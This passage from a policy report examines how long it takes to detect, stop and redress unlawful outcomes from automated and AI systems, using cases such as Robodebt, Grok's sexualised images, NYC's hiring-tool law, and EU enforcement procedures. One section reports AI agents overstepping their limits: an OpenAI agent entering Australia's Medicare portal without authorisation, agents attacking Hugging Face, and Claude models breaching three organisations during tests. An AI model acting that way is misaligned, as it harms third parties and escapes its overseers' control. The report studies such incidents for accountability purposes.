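The British case was still undecided nine months later. In an update on 14 October, Ofcom wrote that it would now use the evidence it had gathered to decide whether X had met its duties. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X failed, it must issue a provisional view and let X respond before reaching a final decision. The investigation cannot cover images created in the standalone Grok service, because of gaps in how British online safety law treats chatbots. Ofcom nevertheless reports that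 the company restricted that service after informal talks with the regulator, first for images of real people in revealing clothing and later for pornographic content in Britain.

The European case had no outcome either by 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) called it a critical test of the law in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* lists only two fines under that law. The Commission imposed the one against X in December 2025, before most of the images existed, and the other was against the shopping platform Temu. Canada's privacy commissioner moved faster and found that Grok had broken privacy law by enabling the images. Mullick (2026) reported the finding in *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over Deepfake images* on 11 June, 164 days after the feature's launch and almost five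 months after the January restrictions.

X's own risk assessment was the only European procedure early enough to prevent the images. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If the Commission agrees, it will have established that X had a duty to assess Grok before the harm occurred. But a platform that assesses itself can still miss or play down the danger, even when it assesses the right product.

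### A new ban and old websites

The scandal also led the EU to change the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), the Act has since 2 December 2026 banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of people without their consent. Companies may not sell such systems or put them into service in the EU, and nobody may use them there. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum penalty for a company as €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. Although fast for legislation, the ban came far too late for the people already pictured, taking effect almost 11 months after X's January restrictions.

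On the same day, the Commission sent questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about apps that digitally undress people. Yet nine of the ten most popular websites of this kind remained accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* attributes that count to Agora Digitale Transformation, a German think tank. It also reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act, fifteen months after the deadline, and that eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

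One day is too short to judge a ban. But the count gives an unusually clean starting point for measuring delay, because outsiders had identified the likely offenders on the day the rule began to apply. Any delay from now on comes from the stages after identification.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or should enforce those it already has. The case of the nine websites supports her doubts about new rules, since a ban changes little without an authority to enforce it. The British case suggests that new rules can be necessary, because existing ones did not allow Ofcom to open a case about the standalone chatbot. Grok's case seems to have involved both a lack of enforcement and gaps in the rules.

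### AI agents in 2026

In another Australian case, in 2026, the government was the injured party. At about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June (18 June in the United States), an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally gained unauthorised access to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and the agent lacked some of the safeguards in the company's public models.

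Australian government systems did not detect the intrusion. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* explains that OpenAI found it later, through a review it had started after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), also from Information Age, reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company told the Australian government 29 days later, on 10 September, by writing to a mailbox for security tips from the public.

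Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, found the email almost 36 hours after it was sent, during a daily check on the afternoon of 11 September. They confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email. The public learned of it on 24 September, 97 days after it happened. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay in notifying the government and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

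The damage appears to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". No court has ruled on whether the access was legal. The access ended within about an hour, so there was nothing ongoing for a regulator to stop. Earlier notice could have let the agency repair the portal in August, or even June, before someone malicious found the same weakness.

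At Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, the delay was much shorter. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, at most nine days after the attack began, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, later counted about 700 participating agents. An attack of that size is easier to notice than a single agent in a statistics portal, which probably explains much of the difference in delay.

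On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public learned of the earliest events three to four months after they happened. This is an upper limit on the time to detection, because the company and the affected organisations could have known sooner.

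All of these agents were still in training or tests, not in public use, when they reached other people's systems, so they count only loosely as deployed systems. This made little difference to the organisations affected.

### The cases side by side

For each stage, the table gives the earliest date that the evidence supports. The table lists more than one date where a case has several possible dates.

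| Case | Onset | Detection | Correction | Determination | Redress | Number harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt (simple automation) | 2015 pilot | legal warning November 2014; public complaints by early 2017 | November 2019 to mid-2020 | March 2017 (one debt); November 2019 (Federal Court) | settlements in November 2020 and September 2025 | about 430,000 debts |
| MiDAS (simple automation) | October 2013 | by April 2015 | August 2015 | no court trial; agency's own review by 2017 | refunds by 2017; settlement October 2022 | about 34,000 wrong automated findings |
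| Dutch benefits model | 2013 | warnings about the wider affair in 2017 | nationality removed October 2018; model stopped 2020 | July 2020 | offer of €30,000 each in December 2020 | more than 40,000 parents in the wider affair |
| Waymo and school buses | 20 August 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025, or March 2026 | none by November 2026 | none known | 24 violations in Austin, no collisions |
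| Grok images | 29 December 2025 | within days | partial, 8 and 14 January 2026 | Canada, by 11 June 2026; Britain and EU undecided | none known | 1.8 to 3 million sexualised images, not all unlawful |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | by 12 August 2026 | access ended the same day; portal repairs from September | none known | none known | no known access to patient records |
| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | by 16 July 2026 | containment from 20 July 2026 | none known | none known | one company |
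| Anthropic's tests | April 2026 | by 30 July 2026 | not clear | none known | none known | three organisations |

In Australia and the Netherlands, correction came years after people inside government had explained what was wrong. The departments already had enough information to stop, though better detection would have helped some victims. Michigan's agency corrected its system within months of the federal lawsuit, but then disputed what it owed for seven years. People could therefore wait longer for compensation than the system had been in use.

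Even if a regulator had opened a case on Grok on the first day, it would have needed the power to restrict the feature immediately. X already had that power. At The New York Times' average rate, each day earlier that X imposed its 8 January restriction would have prevented about 200,000 sexualised images of women. There was no such opportunity with the Medicare agent, because nobody knew about the access until long after it had ended. Only prevention, or a control that acted during the run, could have avoided that intrusion.

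These cases are not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate an average delay. Robodebt and the Dutch affair became famous partly because they lasted so long and harmed so many people, and their dates are available because official inquiries obtained internal documents. A benefits agency that found a similar error in its first week would probably have corrected it without a public inquiry. The Medicare intrusion could easily have been missing from the table, since OpenAI found it only because a different incident led it to review billions of agent runs.

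## Why do unlawful outcomes go unnoticed for so long?

No public register records when unlawful outcomes were first noticed, so researchers have to estimate this from databases of AI incidents. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged three such databases, which rely on media coverage, into 9,001 incidents recorded between January 2016 and September 2026. For the 4,276 incidents whose records also reported when the harm began, the database's date came a median of 117 days after that start. The middle half of these gaps ranged from 5 to 485 days, so a quarter of them were about 16 months or longer.

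This gap is only a rough proxy for the time to detection. It can overstate that time because victims, employees or a local reporter may know of a harm well before it enters a database. The researchers also used 1 January as the start date when a source gave only the year the harm began, which can add almost a year.

Other features of the data make the gap look shorter than it is. A database may list an incident under the date of the event, even if the news came out later. The records end in early September 2026, so a harm that began that January could appear only if the gap was about eight months or less. Breaches that nobody has noticed are missing. These omissions probably matter more than the errors that make the gap look longer, so the typical wait is probably longer than 117 days, but nobody knows by how much.

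The databases also mix very different events. Misuse by malicious actors, such as scams with faked videos, makes up 43% of the incidents, and many of the harms may have been lawful. A fatal crash can be in the news the same day, so we can infer little from it about how long a biased hiring tool would go unnoticed.

Allmendinger and colleagues also checked whether companies reported incidents themselves. Of 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator, the companies reported only 33 (1.7%) in their filings, so anyone who relied on those filings to find out about harm would miss nearly all of it. For half of the incidents, the filings before and after did not even mention that type of risk. The companies may still have known about the incidents they didn't report. Securities law requires them to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important,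 and a few hundred wrongly rejected job applicants may not matter much to Alphabet's investors. A company can also inform a different regulator, as Waymo did with its recall report.

### Failures that set off no alarm

Organisations often use software to monitor their systems for faults, but it may measure the wrong thing. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) is named for cases in which a system is failing while every measurement of it looks normal. Bajaj collected 36 public incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, company reports and the press. In 19 of them, which she calls silent failures, no monitoring alert fired, and people discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

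| Kind of failure | Public incidents | Silent | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as overloaded servers | 4 | 0 | 2 hours |
| Integration, such as out-of-date source documents | 10 | 4 | 48 hours |
| Safety and compliance, such as leaked personal data | 13 | 8 | 72 hours |
| Model drift, such as an unannounced change by the provider | 4 | 2 | 120 hours |
| Evaluation, where the measurement itself is faulty | 5 | 5 | 720 hours |

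These are small groups of incidents that Bajaj selected and labelled herself. A second engineer checked her classification of 20 of them, but not her detection times. Incidents that reach a court or a regulator are usually severe, and failures of evaluation are silent by her definition. The detection times are also hard to reconcile with the labels. Bajaj defines a silent failure as one that people discover after weeks or months, and she labels eight of the 13 safety and compliance failures silent, yet the median detection time for that group is three days. The ranking of the groups is plausible, but the detection times are too unreliable to compare with the 117 days from the incident databases.

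An unlawful decision usually arrives on time and in the right format, without the error message or slow reply that lets software easily detect an overloaded server. For example, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his trip, which the airline's rules did not allow. The reply looked like any other, and no part of the system compared it with the fare policy.

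Sometimes the organisation treats the output as proof that somebody else is at fault. Bajaj includes the British Post Office's Horizon system, which was ordinary accounting software, not AI. From 1999 it produced false discrepancies in branch accounts, and more than 700 people who ran branches were wrongly prosecuted. Because the Post Office trusted the software's figures, each error looked like evidence against the person running the branch. Robodebt also put the burden of proof on its victims.

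Bajaj distinguishes failures that an organisation could detect with the information it has from those it could not. Air Canada could have checked its chatbot's answers against its own rules. But if an employer's hiring software keeps no data on applicants' race, even a well-designed monitor that relies on the software's records cannot directly compare rejection rates across races. The employer would need to obtain the missing data or have an outsider test the software.

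### What a rejected applicant can see

Suppose a hiring tool selects 30% of men for interview but only 24% of equally qualified women. Out of 100 women, it rejects 76. At the men's rate it would still have rejected 70, so there is about an 8% chance that a rejected woman missed the interview because of the difference in treatment, and she gets the same letter as every other rejected applicant.

The employer can see the pattern only after many decisions. It would need results for about 850 men and 850 women to have an 80% chance of finding this difference with a standard statistical test at the usual 5% significance level. An employer with 50 applicants a month would need almost three years to collect them. A provider that screens applicants for hundreds of employers could collect enough results much sooner if its customers let it combine them.

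Outsiders can sometimes compare a system's results across groups themselves. In a 2018 case in Allmendinger and colleagues' data, a researcher ran photos of professional basketball players through two emotion-recognition services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. Both attributed more negative emotions to black players than to white players, and Face++ rated black players as angrier than white players who smiled to the same degree. No player could have discovered this from the score for his own photo. The researcher was able to compare many players' scores because the services accepted anyone's photos, whereas employers rarely let strangers put thousands of test applications through their hiring software.

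Applicants may not know that software assessed them. In Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, the journalist Hilke Schellmann says that job-seekers get a rejection, silence or an invitation to the next round without learning why. Some US states are starting to require more disclosure from employers. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that Illinois has required employers to give notice of AI use since January 2026, although by June the state had postponed its detailed rules on how to do so. Connecticut will require a notice from October 2027. An earlier version of its bill would also have made employers state the core reasons for an adverse decision, but the final law does not, so applicants there may still not learn why they were rejected.

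People complain more readily when they can see what they have lost, as Robodebt's victims could. But they also have to see the notice, which was a problem with MiDAS's questionnaires, and they need time to complain and some idea of where to do it.

The records that would reveal a pattern usually belong to the deployer or the provider. Either may have reasons not to search them, because finding a pattern could force it to repay people or give plaintiffs evidence against it. Some companies, including Waymo and OpenAI, have searched their records, but outsiders cannot count on it. Rejected job applicants have nothing comparable to the footage that Austin's school district had from its own bus cameras.

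### Two complaints in two years

New York City has tried to make hiring software more visible through Local Law 144, which it began to enforce on 5 July 2023. The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it will use the tool. Each violation can cost an employer up to $1,500 a day.

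The auditor calculates *impact ratios*, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. In the example above, the ratio for women is 24% divided by 30%, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer complies by measuring and publishing the results, even if they are poor. Other laws determine whether the employer has discriminated.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. On its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, it invites the public to report employers that used a tool without meeting the requirements. Candidates can do that only if they know a tool was used. They are supposed to learn this from the notice, so an employer that illegally omits it also makes a complaint less likely.

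The department had received no complaints about the law by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Hoodline (2026) reports that the audit found only two complaints.

The same department receives far more complaints about breaches that workers can see. It received 200 complaints in 2023 about the city's Fair Workweek rules on work schedules, according to citymeetings.nyc's *What were the numbers of Fair Workweek violation complaints received* (2024). In the year to June 2017 it registered 310 valid complaints about sick leave, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report On The Department Of Consumer And Worker Protection’s Enforcement*. The comparison is crude because these laws cover different groups of workers. But workers know when they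 aren't paid for a sick day, while a candidate who doesn't get a notice may not know that one was due.

Some complaints probably got lost. When the state auditors called the city's 311 hotline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. But even if the hotline also lost three-quarters of genuine complaints, the two that arrived would mean that only about eight were made. Better call handling would help, but most of the people affected apparently never called.

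The department also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors examined the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. The violations are unproven, and several may involve the same company. But the difference is large enough to suggest that the department missed real problems, especially since it had not used its own formal procedure or asked the city's technology office for help.

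Both reviews also started with the companies least likely to be hiding something. The department had taken the 32 names from lists by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union of companies that had published a bias audit. Those lists left out employers that published nothing, although they could have committed the most basic violation. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which of these employers broke the law, because an employer need not publish anything if its software falls outside the legal definition. Schellmann says that many avoid the law by pointing to some human involvement in the decision. *Null Compliance* (2024) concludes that problems with the law make it impossible for researchers to know whether it is reducing or increasing discrimination in hiring.

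In its response, the department said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations fully and one in part. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the auditors had found. This account comes from Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy sells help with such audits and benefits from stricter enforcement. A small agency has a good reason to start with complaints, because it can then spend its time on cases where somebody thinks they were wronged, but so few people complain under Local Law 144 that this approach leaves the department almost nothing to investigate.

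### Inspections without a complaint

A regulator could instead choose companies and inspect them whether or not anyone has complained. The time to detection then depends on how often it inspects and how many breaches each inspection catches. If it inspects every *N* days and each inspection has a probability *s* of catching a breach, the average time to detection is:

*T*detection = *N* × (1/*s* − 1/2)

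If inspections take place every *N* days, a breach that starts at a random time goes undetected for an average of *N*/2 days before the first inspection, and for another *N* days each time an inspection misses it. With perfect annual inspections, the average delay is about 183 days, which is longer than the median gap in the incident databases. If each annual inspection catches half of all breaches, the average rises to about 548 days. Monthly inspections with the same detection rate would reduce it to about 45 days.

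Suppose that all 17 potential violations the auditors found in New York were genuine, and that the city's single finding was one of them. The city's review would then have caught about 6% of the violations, and annual reviews of that quality would take more than 16 years on average to find a given breach. This estimate is optimistic because it treats each review as an independent chance to find the breach. A reviewer who repeats the same method is likely to miss the same problem again, so improving the review would help more than repeating it.

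The evidence that inspections find breaches is stronger than the evidence that they shorten the whole delay. The New York comparison found breaches, and Michigan's review of old fraud findings uncovered thousands of errors that individual appeals had not stopped. On correction, Allmendinger and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, which found that AI providers narrowed the gaps in their products' error rates after an independent audit made those gaps public. The companies did this without a court ruling, but they faced bad publicity about named products, and an inspection whose results stay confidential may have less effect. In August 2026, Washington Legal Foundation still described stricter enforcement in New York as a possible result of the Comptroller's audit.

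City & State (2026) reports that a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability will examine the algorithms that city agencies use and create a process for public complaints. The office was due by June 2026, and City Hall has budgeted six positions for it. It will not cover private employers. Hoodline describes a separate bill that would create an AI office within the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, with an online complaint portal and a duty to inform the public. The portal could solve the problem of the lost calls, and public information might help candidates recognise a missing notice, but neither would let applicants see how the software treated everyone else.

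Regulators could also use AI to look for breaches. Researchers and journalists have shown that language models can sort through more material than a small team could read. Allmendinger and colleagues used them to classify the 9,001 incidents and to search 18,229 company filings for AI risks. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's labels agreed closely with a human's, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The New York Times did something similar with Grok's images. A labour regulator could use such a model to search employers' websites for bias audits that are more than a year old, a check that New York's department does not routinely make.

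That would work only for public material. To find the difference between men and women in the hiring example, a regulator would need the employer's records and the legal power to demand them. It would also have to deal with false alarms. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 employers are breaking the law, and that a screening model flags 90% of them along with 5% of the others. It would flag 670 employers, 180 correctly and 490 wrongly. The regulator could find most of the offenders by inspecting those 670 instead of all 10,000, but if it fined them without checking, most of the employers it punished would be innocent.

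Michigan's agency made roughly that mistake with MiDAS, and in the Netherlands the benefits model's selection was discriminatory despite human checks. A regulator that uses AI to choose whom to inspect would therefore need to check those choices as well as the final decisions, for instance by also inspecting some employers at random.

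## Why does it take so long to stop a system once the harm is known?

A regulator that learns of a breach usually cannot order an immediate stop. It first has to establish that the law covers the system and the company, obtain the company's records, set out its case, hear the company's answer and write a decision that will survive an appeal. These steps protect people and companies from mistaken orders, but the system normally keeps running during them. A company can always stop the system sooner voluntarily, so the procedure matters most when the company disputes the breach or sees no reason to hurry.

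### Whom can the law address?

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo car after an illegal U-turn. They could not write a ticket because California ticketed drivers for moving violations, and the car had no driver. Since July 2026, state law has let police issue the company a notice of noncompliance, which carries no fine. The notice brings the violation to the attention of the Department of Motor Vehicles, which grants driverless-car companies their permits and can suspend them.

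Texas law treats the owner of an automated driving system as the driver for traffic offences, so police in Austin could cite Waymo over the school buses. But a 2017 Texas law stopped cities from regulating driverless cars, and the state did not require companies to hold an authorisation until 2026. In November 2025, the Austin school district could only ask Waymo to keep its cars off the road at certain hours.

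The EU has a similar difficulty with the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face and other organisations during tests in 2026. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told the press that the Commission would not apply the rules to testing itself, but that they apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as the official believes happened with Hugging Face. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research, despite the Act's exemptions for research. Either argument could end up in court, where judges would have to decide whether the Act applies before considering what the agents did.

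Even when the law clearly applies, it may not be obvious which authority should act. According to the legal news site Mondaq, under the AI Act the European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models, AI systems that a provider builds on its own model, and AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise the rest. If a small firm's hiring tool discriminates because of a flaw in the OpenAI model underneath it, a national authority is responsible for the tool and the AI Office for the model. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that this division could hinder timely intervention. They base this on the structure of the Act, since there are no completed cases yet to measure the effect.

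### One case from start to finish

The first fine under the Digital Services Act, against X in December 2025, gives a better idea of how long each step takes. The case concerned the platform's design and transparency, not AI. The relevant duties had applied to X since late August 2023. According to SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act* (2023), the Commission first examined a risk assessment and a transparency report that X had submitted that autumn, along with its answers to a formal request for information. It opened proceedings in December 2023 and sent X its preliminary findings in July 2024. Preliminary findings set out the suspected breaches so that the company can respond before any decision.

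The Commission fined X €120 million for misleading blue checkmarks that anyone could buy, an inadequate public record of advertisements, and obstacles for researchers who wanted access to data (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). The fine did not end these breaches. X had 60 working days to tell the Commission what it would do about the checkmarks, and 90 to submit an action plan for the other two breaches (SCL, 2025, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). A board of national regulators then had a month to give its opinion on the plan.

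Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine* reports that the Commission accepted X's plan in July 2026, subject to an independent audit of the changes. By then, X had changed the label on its checkmarks from "verified" to "premium". It had also appealed, and in September the US government applied to support X in court.

| Step in the case against X | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information to opening | 12 October to 18 December 2023 | 67 |
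| Opening to preliminary findings | 18 December 2023 to 12 July 2024 | 207 |
| Preliminary findings to fine | 12 July 2024 to 5 December 2025 | 511 |
| Fine to accepted remedy plan | 5 December 2025 to July 2026 | 208 to 238 |
| Appeal | from February 2026 | undecided in September 2026 |

The case took about two years and nine months from the request for information to the accepted plan. The longest step by far, at 511 days, came after the Commission had told X what it thought was wrong. X's right to respond explains some of that time, but probably not most of it. The Commission also had to prepare its first decision under a new law, knowing that the company would probably challenge it and that the US government might object. Public documents do not show how much time each of these added.

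### Deadlines for data protection cases

Cross-border cases under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, have taken even longer. The authority in the country where a company has its European headquarters leads the case and must consult the authorities in the other countries concerned. For many large technology companies, the lead authority is Ireland's.

On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, campaigners filed complaints about the legal basis for personalised advertising on Facebook and Instagram. The Irish data protection authority sent its counterparts draft decisions in October 2021. Several objected, and a board of all the national authorities had to settle the dispute. The Irish authority adopted its final decisions on 31 December 2022, four years and seven months after the complaints, and fined the platforms' owner, Meta, a total of €390 million. Regulators spent roughly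 the last 15 months resolving their disagreement. A later Irish inquiry, into TikTok's transfers of European users' data to China, ran from September 2021 to spring 2025. These are prominent cases against companies with many lawyers, so they probably took longer than most.

CADE's *EU adopts new procedural rules to streamline cross-border GDPR enforcement* reports that the EU has responded with a regulation that sets deadlines. An authority will have 15 months to investigate, plus up to 12 more for a complex case, or 12 months in total under a simpler procedure. The Facebook and Instagram investigation took about 41 months to reach a draft, so even 27 months would be a large improvement. A dispute between authorities could still extend the process.

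The deadlines will not help anyone soon. The regulation has been in force since January 2026, but it covers only investigations opened after it becomes applicable on 2 April 2027, according to McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*. The first 15-month deadlines will therefore expire in July 2028, and the extended ones a year later. A decision remains valid even if the authority misses the deadline (Arthur Cox, 2025), but a court can take the missed deadline into account if someone sues the authority for failing to act. This seems a sensible compromise, because cancelling late decisions would reward companies for dragging out their cases.

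### The AI Act's first months

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about three weeks before the Commission gained these powers.

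The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. A request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. A provider that ignores it or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, even if its model is lawful.

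In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks by their agents. A spokesperson later told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, although some newspapers had reported an investigation. No order or fine under the new powers had become public by then. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. If proceedings open in January, the case will have taken about six months from OpenAI's disclosure to reach the stage that the case against X reached in December 2023.

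The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to gather evidence by demanding access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the computers it runs on. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what it is testing. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) welcomed an earlier draft of these powers on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. He argued that a detailed list of powers reduces the risk of long legal battles over access. He also wanted the rules to provide for longer evaluations of the riskiest models because a hurried test can miss a dangerous ability, though this would slow down that step of enforcement.

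After the Commission sends its preliminary findings, the provider gets at least 21 days to reply. The provider can also see the Commission's file, which takes time because the file may contain other companies' secrets. If the Commission wants to disclose information that a company calls confidential, it must give that company a week to object and, if the company objects, issue a reasoned decision. These steps could add weeks or a few months, but they would not alone account for the 511 days in X's case.

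The regulation sets no deadline for the final decision. The only outer limit is a five-year limitation period for imposing a fine, which starts when the conduct ends. Each investigative step restarts this period, up to a maximum of ten years, plus any time the case spends in the EU's courts. The new data protection rules are stricter because they specify when the authority should finish.

Staff numbers may matter as much as deadlines. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 employees in July 2026, with 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its safety team. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, wants the office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That would probably speed up cases involving those providers and delay cases involving smaller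 ones.

The AI Office would not be responsible for many of the systems in this report's earlier cases. The Act classifies most software that screens job applicants or helps decide on benefits as high-risk, which gives providers and deployers extra duties. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, a rejected applicant has to rely on older laws against discrimination and misuse of data.

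The Commission is also drafting procedural rules for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (November 2026) broadly supports the draft but asks for better protection of outsiders who give the Commission information, and for equal treatment on time limits. Uuk had raised the need for such protection in April. A small company that builds its product on another firm's model may be the first to notice a breach, but if it complains, the provider could raise its prices or cut off its access. The adopted rules for general-purpose models protect confidential information in general but do not specifically mention the identity of complainants. If such companies keep quiet, the AI Office will learn of breaches later.

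### Orders before the final decision

An interim measure comes before the final decision, so it requires less proof, but the matter must be urgent. A US federal court, for example, will normally grant a preliminary injunction only if the applicant is likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order. The court also weighs the hardship to both sides and the public interest.

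The EU's test for online platforms and general-purpose models has two main parts. The Commission must make a *prima facie* finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one before a full examination, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage. Under the Digital Services Act, this means damage to the platform's users. The AI Act's wording for general-purpose models is broader and includes damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects.

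The two laws also differ in when the Commission can order interim measures. Under the Digital Services Act, it can do so only as part of proceedings it has already opened. It opened proceedings over Grok's images 18 days after X had introduced its first restriction. Under the rules for general-purpose models, the Commission can order interim measures only before it opens proceedings.

Uuk called this limit arbitrary when it appeared in the draft. He argued that investigations of complex models are likely to take a long time, and that the Commission must be able to react to a serious risk during them. The Commission kept the limit. If it opened a case over poor security in January and learned in June that the model was helping criminals attack hospitals, it could no longer use the emergency power in that case.

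The gap may be smaller than Uuk suggests, because the AI Act separately lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing. But the new rules explicitly confirm those powers only for the period before proceedings, so a provider could dispute their use once proceedings begin. Uuk also wanted the text to state that interim measures apply to models already on the market. The only example in the final version is preventing a model from becoming available, so a provider could argue that they don't.

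For most other AI systems, national authorities have the power to intervene early. If one finds that a system is dangerous and breaks the AI Act, it can tell the company to fix or withdraw the system within 15 working days at most. If the company does not comply, the authority must provisionally restrict or ban the system in its own country. The company's deadline starts only after the authority has evaluated the system.

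Sometimes the threat of an interim measure is enough to stop a system. On 22 April 2024, the Commission opened a case about TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, and announced that it planned to suspend the rewards because they could be addictive, particularly for children. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. In August, 105 days after the case began, it made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU. The rewards were new and a small part of TikTok's business, so the company lost little by giving them up. A company would probably resist much harder if the Commission threatened its main product.

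### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some customers' payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. The Garante's president signed the order alone, under an urgency procedure, before OpenAI had a chance to respond.

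OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. On 11 April the Garante listed the changes it required before it would lift the order, and the service returned on 28 April. OpenAI had added clearer information about its use of data, a form for Europeans to object to the use of their data for training, and a question about users' ages. It had not yet met some of the Garante's demands, such as a more reliable age check.

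The emergency order changed the service within a month, but the ordinary procedure took much longer. In December 2024, almost 21 months after the order, the Garante announced a fine of €15 million. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, three years after the order.

The annulment is a reason to be careful about using the case as a model, although it does not settle whether the emergency order was justified, since the order and the fine were separate decisions. If a court can annul a decision that took a regulator 21 months, a decision the regulator makes in ten days is at least as likely to contain a mistake. OpenAI chose to negotiate in 2023, so no court tested the order while it was in force.

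### Three weeks to suspend Cruise

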